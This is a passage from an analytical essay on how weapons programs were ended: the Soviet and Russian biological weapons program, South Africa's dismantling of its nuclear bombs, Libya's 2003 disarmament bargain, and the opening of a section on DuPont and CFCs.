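In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly demanded that Moscow end the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that the program existed, but Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Soviet leaders had been discussing it since November 1986, when they considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else, which would have preserved their ability to start again.

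Gorbachev failed to end the program, even though he had accepted deep cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons against the military's wishes. Leitenberg points out that military officials habitually lied to him, and that he was losing control of the country and relying on hardliners for support. Secrecy probably also made stopping harder, because to end the program openly he would have had to admit that his government had been breaking a treaty for fifteen years and that he had personally lied about it.

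Yeltsin could blame the program on his predecessors, and under American pressure he acknowledged it in early 1992. In April he issued a decree to end it. He also promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts, and the Defense Ministry kept its institutes working in secret. Yeltsin seems to have assumed that a decree would be enough. Nixon's order had worked better, but he gave it to a military that had already stopped production and largely stopped objecting.

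After more defections, Britain and the United States concluded that the work was continuing. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which promised access to biological sites in all three countries. British and American experts visited civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories. Russian negotiators drew out the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. President Bill Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but by then Yeltsin had lost interest.

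The Trilateral Statement promised inspections, but the officers who had to give inspectors access were the same ones whose work was under suspicion. They had no reason to cooperate. The agreement set no penalty for delay, and the only person who could have overruled them did not try to.

### Where money worked

The civilian part of the program shrank because the Russian state could not pay for it after the Soviet Union broke up, and more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left. American and European programs then offered money to convert its institutes and those of the Agriculture Ministry to peaceful research. In Kazakhstan, the United States paid to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant.

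These payments also allowed verification, because an institute that took Western money had to let Western visitors in. Leitenberg judges that the visitors had enough access to give assurance that the institutes were doing legitimate civilian work. Many governments had feared that weapons knowledge and material would spread to other countries when thousands of specialists lost their pay, but he also finds that virtually none did.

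The three main military institutes stayed closed to outsiders. The Defense Ministry still funded them, so they had little need for what Western governments could offer. Western money thus ended the part of the program whose owner could no longer fund it. It is hard to know whether the scientists would have accepted the same offer in 1985, when the Soviet state still paid them well.

### Russia today

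The State Department (2025) assesses that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program. In its April 2025 report on arms control compliance, it writes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cites, among other reasons, continuing multimillion-dollar renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its annual declarations. The United States and Russia did not discuss the matter in 2024.

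The public version of the report omits the intelligence behind this conclusion, and independent experts have been less certain. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the closed institutes were still making weapons. Zilinskas thought in 2016 that Russia had probably kept its old cultures and written methods, and he worried about an article in which Vladimir Putin predicted that future weapons would use "genetic" technology. One would expect renovation and secrecy from a weapons program, but also from a defensive program run by a secretive military.

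Reports from 2026 add to the suspicion but offer little proof. In August, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said that a laboratory on an isolated Russian island might be doing weapons research, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *HUR* (2026). Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, has an interest in making that claim. In September, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* reported that journalists had then found that the site belongs to an institute already accused of weapons work. The broadcaster's Russian service, Radio Svoboda, added that the center was built between 2021 and 2025 and that a military man runs it.

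In October, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia. Russian officials denied both plague and a laboratory accident while the World Health Organization sought an explanation (Young, 2026, *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*). The State Department formally requested information (Knox, 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). By the end of the month, Russian officials had still not named a cause of death (Young, 2026, *Russia's plague lab mystery*). None of this points to weapons work, but the Soviet response to Sverdlovsk gives outsiders good reason not to accept such denials without evidence.

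Russia rejects the American charges. Under Putin it has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and maintains that even the Soviet program was purely defensive. When the State Department made similar accusations in 2021, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman cited a "lack of any conclusive evidence", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia has also accused Ukraine of breaking the Convention. In June 2026 the general in charge of Russia's biological defense troops said that American intelligence data proved it, according to the state broadcaster RT. Russia had taken a similar complaint to the Security Council in 2022 and asked for an investigation, but the United States, Britain and France, each of which has a veto, voted against it.

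## South Africa dismantles its nuclear weapons, 1989 to 1993

South Africa also built its nuclear weapons in secret, but its secrecy helped a president who wanted to get rid of them. In 1990 and 1991 the white-minority government took apart six nuclear bombs and a partly built seventh, and did not tell the public until 1993. South Africa is still the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

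### Why South Africa built the bomb

The program grew out of an interest in using nuclear explosions for mining and construction, which the United States was also exploring in the 1960s. South Africa's government approved preliminary research in 1971, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved developing an explosive. Accounts differ on when this became a weapons program. Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, maintains that the official aim was peaceful until about 1977 (Stumpf 1995). President F. W. de Klerk and international inspectors both dated the weapons decision to 1974. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites a 1983 American intelligence report that dated it to 1973.

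The government felt increasingly threatened during those years. Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique, and Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, eventually numbering 50,000. Because of apartheid, other countries were restricting arms sales to South Africa and were unlikely to defend it. In 1976 the United States also stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor under international inspection, and kept the money South Africa had already paid. Stumpf thinks the United States lost what little influence it had over the nuclear program as a result.

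The bombs were mainly a way to get American help. In the first stage of the strategy, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would tell the United States or another major power in confidence, hoping to make it intervene. If that failed, it would announce the capability or explode a bomb underground. Stumpf writes that the government approved this strategy in 1978 and never intended to use the weapons offensively. *White Elephants* (Babbage 2004) describes a less orderly process, based on the recollections of the bomb plant's manager. In 1983 the manager became worried that nobody had worked out a proper strategy and formed a group to write one. The last steps of the group's strategy were to detonate a bomb over the ocean and then to threaten to use others on the battlefield. South Africa never went beyond the first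 stage.

The program was cheap. Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years. Babbage cites an official estimate of 750 million rand, less than half a percent of the defense budget, but adds that the African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement, suspected the government of hiding further spending. In 1985 President P. W. Botha limited the arsenal to seven simple bombs, but engineers continued to study more advanced designs.

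### From the first inquiry to the public admission

De Klerk became president in September 1989. He already knew about the bombs because he had been the minister responsible for the AEC. Within two weeks of his election, he appointed a committee of experts. According to Babbage, the committee was asked to weigh whether to keep the deterrent and whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In Stumpf's account, de Klerk had already told officials to investigate how to dismantle the weapons completely and join the treaty. If Stumpf is right, de Klerk had largely made up his mind before the experts met.

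In November the committee recommended scrapping the weapons and keeping their existence and destruction secret. De Klerk agreed, and production stopped. On February 1, 1990, the AEC closed the Y Plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium for the bombs. The next day de Klerk legalized the ANC and announced that he would free its leader, Nelson Mandela. On February 26 he gave the written order to dismantle the weapons.

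A committee carried out the order, with officials from the AEC, the armed forces and Armscor, the state arms company that had built the bombs. Its instructions, reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, were to melt down the uranium and return it to the AEC, clean the bomb plant and convert it to other work, and destroy the components and technical documents. De Klerk also appointed a retired physics professor, W. L. Mouton, to check that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for.

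Dismantling of the first bomb began in July 1990. Armscor moved the uranium at night. It initially posted military guards along the road but withdrew them when local people started asking questions. Workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor of the main uranium room. An Armscor official later said they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the program had ever existed.

South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991, shortly before the work was finished. The last uranium reached the AEC on the night of September 5, ten days before the country's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect. The government then declared its nuclear material but did not mention the bombs. The treaty did not require it to, because it covers only what a country does after joining. Inspectors arrived in November and found about 400 kilograms of weapon-grade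 uranium, which outside observers guessed had come from bombs.

By late 1992 the ANC was pressing for a full account. De Klerk was also worried that rumors of hidden uranium were damaging the country's nuclear exports, according to *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, in which he told parliament on March 24, 1993, that South Africa had built six bombs and destroyed them. CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, called the disclosure an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. Hansard's *South Africa* (1993) records the prime minister telling the British parliament that he had learned of the six devices from de Klerk's statement.

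By the day before de Klerk's speech, officials had destroyed most of the classified documents. De Klerk declared that the country's hands were clean, but the ANC said it would not believe this without full details of the program, the uranium and any foreign help (Los Angeles Times, *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*). The shredding also made journalists suspicious. Carlin (1993) noted in *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* that questions about uranium stocks and nuclear cooperation with other countries remained unanswered.

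### Few people to persuade

Only about 400 people worked on the bombs at any one time, and ministers knew about the program only if they needed to. The program answered directly to the head of government, and the military had little say in it. This secrecy meant that de Klerk never had to argue with people who might have defended the bomb, such as conservative members of parliament and white voters who feared majority rule. They learned of the weapons only after his government had dismantled them. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the Soviet Union, where it shut out officials who might have opposed biological weapons.

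The program's constituency might have grown stronger if de Klerk had waited. Armscor had just finished a new $10 million weapons plant and had drawn up plans for a nuclear missile, which the government had not yet approved. Ending the program still left Armscor and the AEC with other work. Armscor made conventional arms, and the AEC kept its reactor, its enrichment research and the uranium from the bombs. De Klerk told parliament that the uranium and the enrichment technology were "an important asset", so the investment had not been wasted. This answered the sunk-cost objection that deLeon expected to obstruct terminations.

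The staff fared worse than the organizations. Armscor converted its bomb facilities to commercial work but laid off some employees. After the program became public, a group of them reportedly threatened to reveal some of its secrets unless they received more compensation. A small staff is easier to overrule, but each member may know enough to help another country build a bomb, and a government has less control over such people after dismissing them.

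### Why de Klerk ended the program

De Klerk publicly explained the decision by saying that the threat had gone. He cited the end of the Cold War and the agreement of December 22, 1988, which provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia, then under South African control, to become independent. But the Cold War ended too late to explain his first steps. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, about two months after he ordered the inquiry, and the Soviet Union lasted until the end of 1991. At most, events in Europe made it easier to approve the committee's report.

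The Angolan settlement fits the dates better, but P. W. Botha stayed president for nearly eight months after it and did not end the program. Babbage also points out that a few secret bombs would have cost little to keep and would not have endangered the country. The bombs had never been much use against South Africa's most serious threat, revolt at home, and its conventional forces were already far stronger than its neighbors'. The settlement explains why South Africa no longer needed the bombs but not why de Klerk hurried to destroy them.

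De Klerk had more to gain from ending South Africa's isolation. According to Stumpf, the government had believed for years that joining the NPT would bring no real benefit without political reform. Once de Klerk planned to negotiate with the ANC, joining became worthwhile. Soon after his inauguration, his foreign minister, Pik Botha, urged him to free Mandela, dismantle the weapons and join the treaty, according to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023). After South Africa joined, the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa returned to the IAEA's General Conference after 12 years away. The government could seek approval while keeping the dismantling secret because other governments were rewarding it for joining the treaty, which did not require it to admit that it had built bombs.

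Babbage finds a third explanation most convincing, that de Klerk wanted to "tie the hands" of a future ANC government. The argument draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies join human rights treaties partly to restrict future governments. De Klerk's government may have feared that the ANC would use the bombs or pass the technology to its allies. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the Y Plant closed the day before de Klerk legalized the ANC. After his speech, he said that the country "will never be able to build a nuclear device again", as quoted in *S. Africa Once Had 6 A-Bombs* in The Roanoke Times.

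De Klerk denied this motive, as The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* notes, although he would have had good reason to do so during negotiations with the ANC. The destruction of the blueprints is weak evidence for it, because any government that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have destroyed them, and IAEA inspectors recommended destroying those that were left. The strongest evidence against Babbage is that de Klerk left the uranium for the next government, although under international inspection. If he had mainly wanted to deny the ANC a bomb, he could have sold the uranium abroad or diluted it.

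It is harder to test how much de Klerk's own convictions mattered. His foundation writes that he had always doubted the case for the weapons and found the idea of using them against neighboring countries appalling. *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa* (Das, 2022) reports that he later told an interviewer they would be "morally indefensible to use". These accounts all come from de Klerk or his admirers, years afterward. In his 1993 speech, he gave strategic and economic reasons. Still, he acted within weeks, while Botha, from the same party, had not acted for months, so it probably mattered who was president.

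Das argues that moral pressure from outside the government also contributed. The ANC, the Anti-Apartheid Movement and a campaign against nuclear collaboration with South Africa presented the bomb and apartheid as parts of the same wrong. Das compares their language with the government's public statements but cannot show how officials reacted in private, because most of the relevant documents were gone, so Das claims only that the campaign likely played a role. Its effect was probably indirect. Activists helped to isolate South Africa, which gave de Klerk a reason to change policy, but no surviving document shows that their moral argument persuaded him.

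The evidence best supports two causes acting together. The Angolan settlement made the bombs unnecessary, and de Klerk's decision to negotiate an end to apartheid made treaty membership valuable. Fear of the ANC may have added urgency. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, also considers several causes together, using dozens of interviews with South African policymakers. These interviews are especially important because the government shredded so many of its records.

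### How inspectors rebuilt the accounts

The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium. They could do this because the government had kept the enrichment plant's operating records, although it had destroyed the weapons designs.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides it into a small amount of product, which is richer in uranium-235, and a large amount of depleted waste. Almost none of the uranium-235 disappears in the process, so

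uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

Inspectors who know the feed, the waste and the losses can work out how much product the plant made and compare that with what the government declared. If the figures do not match, somebody may have hidden material or measured badly.

Measurement error was a serious possibility at the Y Plant. According to Stumpf, the waste held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did. It was spread over more than 270 cylinders, and because waste has little value, the operators had neither mixed the contents evenly nor analyzed them precisely. If the waste held, for illustration, ten times as much uranium-235 as the product, a 2 percent error in measuring the waste would equal 20 percent of the product. For 400 kilograms of product, that is 80 kilograms, more than the 50 to 60 kilograms in each bomb, as estimated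 by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

The first calculation, in 1992, showed a discrepancy. The inspectors then reviewed the plant's history, including shutdowns such as the one in August 1979, when a runaway reaction between the uranium gas and the hydrogen that carried it stopped the plant for months. They also studied chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. This work reduced the discrepancy substantially. As a second check, the inspectors used thousands of operating records to estimate how much the plant could have produced. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with both calculations. By then inspectors had made 22 missions to the country.

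The inspectors also traced the uranium through the weapons program. The AEC and Armscor had each recorded their transfers, so the inspectors could compare their records. They also compared handwritten lists of dismantled bomb parts with log books that showed how each weapon had been built, and checked the identification numbers on surviving pieces. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had kept for a demonstration test, or how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used. The IAEA therefore concluded that the evidence fitted South Africa's account, which is weaker than proof that nothing was missing.

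The IAEA had only one weapons engineer on staff for this work, Kelley, who describes it in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while the uranium accounts took hundreds. South Africa let the team visit every site it asked to see, but the two sides had agreed to exclude foreign suppliers and the military systems for delivering the bombs from the investigation. Outsiders therefore could not test de Klerk's claim that no other country had helped. The IAEA's report mentions that the AEC received tritium, a gas that can make bombs more powerful, in 1977, but it does not name the supplier.

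Kelley's first lesson for future cases is that governments should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it. That conflicts with another aim of disarmament, to stop anyone from using the designs again. The IAEA recommended that South Africa keep its remaining archive for three months and then destroy it. The agency later lost its own files on the daily inspections, and staff who found some of them in 2008 shredded them. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

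### The uranium that stayed

South Africa gave up its bombs, the plant that made them and most of its technical records, but it kept its highly enriched uranium. De Klerk's remark that the country could never build another bomb was therefore an exaggeration. The uranium is the hardest part of a simple bomb to obtain, and South Africa had enough for about seven. Stumpf considers such designs within reach of any reasonably advanced industrial country. A later government could have used the uranium to build bombs again, but only by leaving the treaty or deceiving inspectors.

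The government kept the uranium mainly for commercial reasons. SAFARI-1 makes radioactive isotopes for medicine, and de Klerk said uranium from the bombs would allow it to make more. South Africa had also learned in 1976 that a foreign supplier could cut off its fuel. The NPT allows members to own highly enriched uranium if inspectors can monitor it, and Kelley writes that other governments trusted South Africa enough to accept this. They did not trust Libya, which had to give up even a single storage cylinder of uranium gas. The United States has since repeatedly asked South Africa to hand over its remaining stock, without success.

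South Africa defends its right to enrich uranium for similar reasons. It mines uranium and could earn more by processing it before export, which was one of the original arguments for enrichment. The treaty allows enrichment for peaceful purposes. So far the economics have been poor. A second, larger enrichment plant, which made fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station, closed in 1995 because fuel was cheaper on the world market.

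### Whether the case applies elsewhere

Babbage warns against using South Africa as a model because no other nuclear power has faced the same domestic situation. How much this matters depends on why de Klerk acted. If he mainly wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC, the case is weak evidence about governments that expect to stay in power. If he acted because a war had ended and joining a treaty had become valuable, other governments could face similar incentives. Stumpf draws the second lesson and argues that outside pressure works only up to a point, after which someone must resolve the regional conflict. Kelley is similarly cautious about verification, which in South Africa relied on a government that had invited the inspectors and cooperated with them, and still took almost two decades to complete.

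The outcome was unique, but several of its causes were also present when Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. Nixon, like de Klerk, took office with no stake in defending the program he inherited, and both programs were cheap, had few workers and were of doubtful military use. A more serious limitation of the case is that de Klerk gave up weapons he thought his country no longer needed. P. W. Botha, who faced Cuban troops in Angola for most of his time in office, limited the number of bombs but kept building them.

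## Libya trades its weapons programs for normal relations

Unlike South Africa, which dismantled its bombs before admitting that it had any, Libya under Muammar Gaddafi negotiated the end of its weapons programs with Britain and the United States. On December 19, 2003, after nine months of secret talks, Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear program, destroy its chemical weapons and give up its longer-range missiles. It expected the United States to lift sanctions in return. Eight years later, American, British and other NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Other governments have since cited his death as a reason to keep their weapons.

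### What Libya had

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began looking for a nuclear bomb within a year. He first tried to buy one from China, Pakistan and India, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how Western pressure on Libya worked. When they refused, he spent heavily on equipment that Libya had too few scientists to use. A Japanese plant for processing uranium arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libya never operated it.

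Libya's best chance of getting a nuclear weapon came from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. Khan sold centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them in chains called cascades. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of an old design in 1997 and later ordered 10,000 of a better one. Parts for these began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotors, which spin the gas, never came.

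The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concluded that Libya could not design or make the components of a nuclear weapon. Khan had supplied warhead designs, but inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked on them. They also reported that none of Libya's three small centrifuge cascades was complete in April 2002, while *They Will Laugh at Us* says Libya had one working cascade of nine centrifuges. Nine would have been far too few to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

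Libya had gotten further with chemical weapons. It declared nearly 25 metric tons of sulfur mustard, which blisters skin and lungs, and several thousand empty bombs designed to carry chemical agents, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American official told reporters that Libya had made the mustard more than a decade before the 2003 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

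### Lockerbie and the sanctions

In December 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan agents, and in 1992 the United Nations banned flights and arms sales to Libya. The United States already had its own sanctions, which were especially damaging because Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had gone to junkyards for old parts. *Who “Won” Libya?*, by Jentleson and Whytock, also describes inflation of up to 50 percent, a coup attempt and an Islamist revolt during the 1990s.

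Libya hinted in 1992 that it might negotiate over its weapons, but Washington was not interested. The victims' families opposed any dealings with Gaddafi, and American officials still hoped he would lose power. Libyan officials concluded that concessions would bring no reward, and they revived the nuclear program in 1995.

The breakthrough came in 1998, when Britain and the United States separated the disputes. They offered to suspend the UN sanctions if Libya handed over the two suspects for trial in the Netherlands, but American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons. Gaddafi could therefore settle one dispute and see whether the other side kept its word before he risked settling the next. He surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion.

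Libya and the United States began secret talks in May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered to end its weapons programs at the first meeting. The Americans chose to deal with Lockerbie first, and Libya kept buying from Khan. Gaddafi seems to have been preparing both for a deal and for the failure to reach one.

### The talks of 2003

In March 2003, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. A British officer took the message to Washington as the invasion of Iraq began. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) uses interviews with participants to describe what followed; Tobey had served on the National Security Council staff. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair left the talks to their intelligence services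 and told very few people. They excluded Israel and John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, who favored removing Gaddafi. The Libyan negotiators also wanted secrecy, because officials with a stake in the programs were urging resistance. In Libya, as in South Africa, secrecy made it harder for supporters of the weapons programs to organize.

For six months Libya asked for rewards first and refused inspections. Gaddafi feared that a confession would give the United States a pretext for war, as Iraq's supposed weapons had. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD", he told his foreign minister. In September Gaddafi met Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the American side, and denied having such weapons.

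On October 3, Italian authorities found five containers of centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. They were listed as "used machine parts". Bolton planned a press conference, but the CIA's director stopped him, and a British officer took the evidence privately to Tripoli. Saif later said this discretion had convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Within two weeks, Libya let in a team of American and British experts. In November, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of Libya's program. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans finally admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over the warhead designs.

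American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein on December 13, and Gaddafi hesitated again. Blair called him on December 18 and promised that a clear public statement would get a positive response. Libya's foreign minister read the statement publicly the next day.

In January 2004, an American military aircraft flew out about two tons of uranium gas and the most important centrifuge parts. In March, a ship collected the bulkier equipment, including missiles and their launchers. The United States eased its sanctions in stages that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

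### Why Gaddafi agreed

Bush presented the agreement as a result of the Iraq war, and Vice President Dick Cheney emphasized that it came days after Saddam's capture. Fear probably played a part. Libya's foreign minister recalled a message from Bush in 2001 threatening to destroy the weapons if Gaddafi kept them. But Libya had made approaches in 1992 and 1999, years before the invasion, and it responded to the threats after September 11 by paying Khan at least $100 million for a complete enrichment plant. By the time Saddam was captured, Libya had already revealed nearly everything, and the capture almost stopped Gaddafi from finishing the deal. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, American threats worked only once Gaddafi believed that giving in would keep him safe. That fits the sequence of events well, although nobody can know whether he would have cared about assurances if he had not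 felt threatened.

Sanctions better explain what Gaddafi wanted. In 1998 he sided with officials who favored foreign investment, which American sanctions obstructed. He was not desperate, since higher oil prices had roughly doubled Libya's oil revenue by 2003. Jentleson and Whytock give most weight to the combination of pressure, step-by-step exchanges and a limited American aim of changing Libya's policies while leaving its government in place.

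The program's failures meant that Libya had less to lose by giving it up. Still, Gaddafi kept funding it until the autumn of 2003, and Libyan leaders thought they were only a few years from a bomb. Then they learned that the CIA had penetrated their main supplier, which Tobey thinks probably convinced them that they could not succeed. This discovery may have mattered more than the idle equipment, since Gaddafi had tolerated that for two decades.

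### The hidden shells

Libya admitted what its questioners already knew. This worked for the nuclear program because Western intelligence had been watching the seller, A. Q. Khan. Even so, the IAEA described many of Libya's statements only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it lacks the information to confirm a claim. The visiting teams had nothing like the Khan recordings to check what Libya said about its chemical weapons. The American who ran the removal praised the Libyans for taking inspectors wherever they asked to go, but the inspectors could not ask to see stores they did not know about.

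After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government announced that it had found undeclared chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors confirmed the find and reported that Gaddafi's government had destroyed only 54 percent of its declared mustard agent before the disposal plant broke down in February 2011 (OPCW, 2012). In January 2014, Libya destroyed its final batch of 517 artillery shells, eight bombs and 45 bomb components, many of them from the hidden stock, according to Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014).

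The hidden stock was small, and raised Libya's total to 26.3 metric tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. But Gaddafi had declared empty bombs and mustard stored in tanks while hiding filled weapons, which an army could have used at once.

### Gaddafi's overthrow

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces moved to crush them. On March 17 the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and an American-led coalition started bombing two days later. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO mainly aimed to overthrow Gaddafi. He died on October 20. Space War's *World hails Kadhafi death as end of tyranny* (2011) reported that President Barack Obama called it "a momentous day in the history of Libya".

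Whether this broke the bargain depends on what the United States and Britain had promised. The United States never gave Libya a written security guarantee, but Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in 2006 promising not to use force against each other's territory or political independence. Defenders of the intervention can argue that an agreement about weapons did not allow Gaddafi to kill his own citizens. He had also broken the bargain by hiding the shells, although nobody in the coalition knew that yet.

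American officials barely discussed how intervening in Libya might affect other countries' willingness to disarm. According to memoirs of the White House meetings, senior advisers argued over a possible massacre, and Obama recalled that only a few younger staff members worried about the effect on countries like Iran. Bush and Blair had hoped that Libya's rewards would persuade others to disarm, but their successors were dealing with an emergency and had little reason to preserve that example.

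### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, more than any country but Russia and the United States had. Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads and its own missile industry, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have bypassed the codes, but keeping the arsenal would have been expensive and would have set Ukraine against both Moscow and Washington. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The Americans insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

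Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons but did not fight, and the memorandum did not require them to. In Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the missile specialist Debalina Ghoshal sees this as a warning against trading weapons for promises that nobody can enforce.

### What North Korea and Iran concluded

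Days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenseless. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own. According to Peace Magazine, North Korea reacted angrily when American officials proposed a "Libyan model" for it in 2018, and linked Gaddafi's fall to his disarmament.

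These statements are weak evidence that Gaddafi's death caused North Korea or Iran to keep its program. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, when Libya was still receiving the benefits of its agreement, and Iran's enrichment program began before that agreement. Both governments had other reasons to keep their programs. Gaddafi's death did give them an argument that American negotiators found hard to answer, and it probably meant the United States would have to offer more in any later deal.

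Events in Iran have strengthened that argument. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during negotiations. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has suffered no such attack. In August 2026, the Greek news site Skai called American policy toward the two countries inconsistent but said it had a strategic logic. However, Iran had neither disarmed nor built a bomb, so its case mainly shows that stopping partway is dangerous.

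Russia has also made this argument. The Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli quoted Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov as saying in June 2026 that Gaddafi's enemies overthrew and killed him after Libya gave up its nuclear program. Russia did not veto the 2011 resolution, and it later invaded Ukraine, which had given up nuclear weapons.

### Whether the bargain was a mistake

There is a good case that Gaddafi chose badly. NATO would have thought much harder about bombing a country that might have a nuclear weapon. He gave up equipment he could not easily replace in exchange for promises that a later government could ignore. Ukraine made a similar exchange and lost territory to Russia, which had signed the agreement.

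The decisions by Libya and Ukraine can also be defended. Libya had no bomb in 2003 and, given the state of its program and the exposure of its supplier, would probably not have had one by 2011. Refusing the bargain would have meant continued sanctions and perhaps an earlier attack, while accepting it brought Gaddafi several years of trade and diplomatic recognition. A bomb would also have been little use against the uprising that began his fall. Ukraine gave up weapons it could not launch, at a time when it badly needed Western help. A bad outcome does not prove that either decision was wrong at the time, although both governments could reasonably have demanded stronger promises.

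The agreement with Libya looks better for everyone else. The country fell into civil war again in 2014, and by 2016 its government feared that terrorists might seize the remaining ingredients for chemical weapons. A Danish-led operation shipped these chemicals to Germany, where the OPCW verified their destruction in November 2017. The uranium gas and centrifuge parts had left Libya in 2004, so terrorists could not seize them there.

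## DuPont stops making chlorofluorocarbons

In 1975 the American chemical company DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, one of its best-known products, if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. In the thirteen years before it announced in 1988 that it would stop, DuPont itself judged whether the evidence met that condition.

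### The product and the hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. General Motors' laboratories developed them in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. They are cheap, do not burn and are not toxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's political strategy.

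CFCs are also very stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In a 1974 paper, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and cataracts.

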